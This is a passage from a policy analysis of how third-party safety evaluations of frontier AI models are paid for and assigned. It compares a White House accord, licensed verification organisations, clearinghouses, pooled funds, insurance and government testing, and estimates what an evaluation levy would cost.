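*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. The first is a set of controls on models during training and use. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.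 *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation.

In early December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a developer could meet the first deadline just by signing a contract.

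It's also unclear who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit them, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open. Using the budgets worked out earlier, one developer could keep the promise with a $31,100 evaluation and another with a $1,185,000 one.

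The board committee may be the most useful part of the accord, because it gives an auditor someone to report to besides the managers who want to launch a model. It would be even more useful if it also chose the auditor. Investors chose the auditors in Mayhew and Pike's experimental markets, with good results.

### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would watch the results and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that did poorly.

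More recent versions call these firms independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They expect private firms to write better standards and keep them current, because these firms are closer to the technology and have to compete.

A Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 sets up a pilot scheme in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to AI Frontiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal officials. Virginia has ordered a study that could lead to a licensing bill in early 2027.

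Accounts of California's SB 813 conflict. AI Frontiers wrote that the bill, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, had failed. But Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from late October 2026, lists SB 813 among the laws enacted that year. In the version it describes, a state agency convenes working groups to write standards for IVOs, with no mention of protection from lawsuits. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from selling AI audits.

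AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own IVO, so IVOs would compete for the approval of the companies they certify. Vehicle-testing stations in a similar position in Chile became lenient, despite weekly visits from officials.

Advocates of regulatory markets rely on the licence to prevent this, since a lenient regulator could lose its whole business. However, a licence only increases an evaluator's loss if it is exposed, and doesn't make exposure more likely. In the earlier example, even an evaluator that stood to lose all three of its clients needed to face a 33% chance of exposure before honesty became the more profitable choice. The government would have to find the missed dangers itself or pay someone else to look, although the case for private regulators starts from the government's lack of expertise.

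A certificate's legal value also affects whether a thorough evaluation is worth buying. Suppose a developer fixes whatever its evaluator finds and pays for all the harm caused by unsafe models that slip through. On the earlier figures, a thorough evaluation is then worth its extra cost to the developer if a failure would cost more than $11.5 million in damages. If a certificate halved the damages, as a partial defence in court might, the threshold would double to $23 million. If it removed them completely, a thorough evaluation would save the developer nothing in court, and the developer would do best to buy the cheapest valid certificate. Connecticut's approach, in which a certificate helps in court without fully protecting the company, is therefore safer than complete protection.

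### Letting someone else choose

A smaller reform would let the developer keep paying but have someone else choose the evaluator. The laboratory experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés supports this reform, since being chosen by the firm made auditors lenient but being paid by it did not.

Random assignment is harder when there are few specialists, but it could work with only two qualified candidates for each kind of test. If a coin toss decides who gets the next job, neither can win more work by being lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also form consortia or subcontract parts of a job, which would allow a draw among teams rather than individual specialists. The developer would still control access and might cooperate less with an evaluator it hadn't wanted.

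The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. This closely resembles the changes that made auditors more honest in Gujarat, although accreditation is a weaker check than repeating the auditor's work.

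The proposal's main weakness is that the fees are voluntary. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out, and its competitors may then see less reason to pay. Developers might feel pressure to join if customers learned to distrust those outside the scheme, or if a government bought AI only from members. Without such pressure, the clearinghouse would mostly examine companies with little to hide.

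Political interference is another risk for a federal body. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it would leave the technical work to private auditors and have the government oversee them. This division protects individual findings from political interference better than it protects the clearinghouse, which would still decide which auditors get accredited and which get work.

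### A pooled fund

Writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a pooled fund. Frontier developers would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. For top companies, whose capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money.

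Under this arrangement, developers would no longer pay evaluators directly, but they would still supply most of the money. If two or three of them threatened to leave, the fund might be reluctant to hire evaluators they disliked. Koivula and Tlaie would involve civil society in running the fund, add donations from philanthropists and create a protected channel for reporting interference. They also want sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a fund that depends on voluntary contributions would struggle to impose them. A compulsory levy would solve that problem. An independent administrator would also reduce the antitrust risk, since the law can restrict competitors from jointly choosing suppliers.

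The plan would rotate assessors so that none gets too close to one company. At the earlier costs of $500,000 for an evaluator's first job with a developer and $300,000 for each later one, rotating evaluators after three jobs instead of ten would raise the average cost per job by about 15%, from $320,000 to about $367,000. That seems a modest price for independence, provided a second competent evaluator can take over.

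### Compulsory insurance

A proposal in AI Frontiers would replace the hired certifier with an insurer. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and insurers would need to know how dangerous each model is before setting a price. An insurer that commissions a careless evaluation loses money if a missed danger causes harm, so it has a reason to look for problems that a developer with a launch date would rather not find.

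Insurance can't cover the worst disasters in full, because no insurer has enough capital. Tech Policy Press also sees a role for insurers in its plan for a pooled fund, but warns that AI risks, unlike most car accidents, can be systemic and global. One flaw in a widely used model could produce claims on many policies at once.

However, an insurer that bears only part of the loss can still have reason to care about testing. Suppose one in twenty missed dangers leads to a claim for the full amount of the policy. A thorough evaluation prevents one miss in every ten models, saving the insurer an average of 0.5% of the policy's value per model. A policy worth more than $230 million would then justify the extra $1.15 million. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that even a policy far too small to cover a catastrophe could justify thorough evaluation.

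The calculation fails for harms that never lead to a successful claim, perhaps because nobody can trace an attack to the model that assisted it. Patients had trouble suing the certifier of faulty breast implants, which shows how uncertain such claims can be. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want clear liability laws alongside insurance. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks.

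### Testing by public bodies

Governments could also do the most sensitive tests themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Removing developers' fees doesn't help much if the public body still needs their permission to test. CAISI also focuses largely on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and argues that it isn't independent of industry influence.

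A legal duty would remove that dependence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could launch its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. If there were 20 major releases a year and each needed eight weeks of testing, CAISI would be testing an average of about three models at once, and more when launches came close together.

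The same framework assumes that a new industry of private assessors would do much of the work. The Institute questions this because there are only about five frontier developers, and a government team could be faster and more independent than an industry built from nothing. A public team would have no client to lose and could keep its staff between launches. It might still struggle to match developers' salaries, and a government that wanted its country's companies to win a technological race could pressure its testers.

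Governments and private evaluators could also divide the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sets out nine criteria for choosing whether government teams, government contractors, outside groups with grants, or AI companies should develop an evaluation. A different organisation could then run it. For example, a government could develop secret tests for biological weapons and lend them to several private evaluators. Sharing the tests would spread the cost of developing them, which is one of the largest, and let officials compare evaluators' results on the same material.

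### Checking the evaluators

Most of these proposals need someone to judge the evaluators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that inspects financial auditors. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of audit quality.

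Their plan would have auditors examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, rather than only test models before release. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would expire when those assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major update. To limit conflicts of interest, auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

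Each audit would also have one of four assurance levels:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information, so they rely less on the company's word. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Level 3 would examine the company more deeply and take fewer of its claims for granted, but isn't yet feasible.
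- Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and isn't feasible yet either.

These levels would help a reader tell a quick test through a chat window from a long investigation inside the company. But they mainly describe what the auditor could see, and a careless auditor can miss problems even with excellent access. The supervising body would still need to measure how well auditors detect problems, perhaps with back-checks or planted flaws. Supervision alone does not guarantee good audits. In 2024, inspectors found deficiencies in 39% of the financial audits they examined, more than 20 years after Congress created the board that oversees the auditors.

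Accreditation could also protect established evaluators from competition, because organisations that sell or conduct evaluations would help write the rules. Many of the paper's authors work for such organisations. Brundage and colleagues propose tiers and specialist endorsements, which would at least let a newcomer qualify for a narrow kind of test before it could audit a whole company.

The table compares the main rules and proposals.

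| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who pays | Who chooses | What the pay depends on | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | Usually the developer | Developer | Left to the contract | The Commission oversees the developer |
| Illinois audit | Starts in 2028 | Developer | Developer | Can't depend on results | State officials receive the full report |
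| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31 | Developer | Developer | Not specified | Board committee receives reports |
| Licensed private regulators | Pilot law in Connecticut, bill in Congress | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Left to the contract | Government, through the licence |
| Developer pays but doesn't choose | Proposal | Developer | A neutral party | Could be a flat fee | Whoever makes the choice |
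| Clearinghouse | Proposal | Developers that opt in | Clearinghouse | Fees, details open | Clearinghouse, under government oversight |
| Pooled fund | Proposal | Developers and donors | Fund | Fees, details open | Fund and accreditation bodies |
| Compulsory insurance | Proposal | Insurer, from developers' premiums | Insurer | Left to the contract | Insurer, which loses money on misses |
| Public testing | Voluntary in the US | Taxpayers | Government | Salaries | Government |

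All the rules that are in force or have a start date let the developer choose and pay its evaluator. Most proposals change who chooses the evaluator, but few address what its pay depends on. None adopts vigilant pay, in which an evaluator loses its fee after a proven miss, although compulsory insurance puts the insurer in a similar position.

### What a levy would cost

A thorough evaluation was estimated earlier to cost $1,185,000. Suppose five frontier developers each make four major releases a year, for a total of 20. One evaluator rarely covers every danger, so a more realistic plan would include three paid thorough evaluations of each model, perhaps on deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons. A second team could repeat one evaluation in five as a back-check.

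The last column compares one developer's share of the cost with Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion, based on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

| What the levy pays for | Evaluations a year | Total cost | Cost per developer | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation of each release | 20 | $24 million | $4.7 million | 0.007% |
| Three evaluations of each release | 60 | $71 million | $14 million | 0.021% |
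| Three, with one in five repeated | 72 | $85 million | $17 million | 0.025% |
| The same, looking for agent failures ten times rarer | 72 | $202 million | $40 million | 0.059% |

For a developer earning revenue at Anthropic's pace, the third option would cost a little over two hours of revenue a year, and the most expensive option would cost less than six. The number of releases is a guess, but doubling it would only double these costs. Five developers paying into Koivula and Tlaie's fund at the suggested rates would raise between $50 million and $250 million, enough to pay for the third option over most of that range.

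The cost would be a greater burden on a smaller company. At the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue, $17 million is 3.4% of a developer's revenue. Charging each developer a percentage of revenue or capital spending would therefore be fairer than a fixed price per release, and would give a struggling company less incentive to delay an evaluation or leave the scheme.

### Obstacles that money would and wouldn't remove

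A levy of this size would end evaluators' reliance on unpredictable grants. It would let them commit to long projects, pay for millions of test runs and offer salaries closer to those at developers. It could also cover new evaluators' fixed security costs and pay for the second teams that back-checks require.

A shortage of staff would soon limit the number of evaluations. Each thorough evaluation takes about 98 weeks of one person's time, including building new tests and reading transcripts. At 46 working weeks a year, 72 evaluations would need about 153 people, more than four times METR's staff. Sharing new tests among four models would reduce that to about 106. Few people have the right skills, so a levy might in its first years raise their pay more than it increased testing. Some of the new evaluators would come from developers' safety teams, which could weaken the developers' own testing.

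Extra funding also can't immediately produce tests that nobody knows how to build. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to create evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. People also disagree about which risks matter most and how they would arise. Extra funding should speed up research on these questions.

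A fund also could not make a developer open its systems to evaluators or delay a launch. An evaluator with funding for eight weeks of testing but permission for only one week would have to return most of the money.
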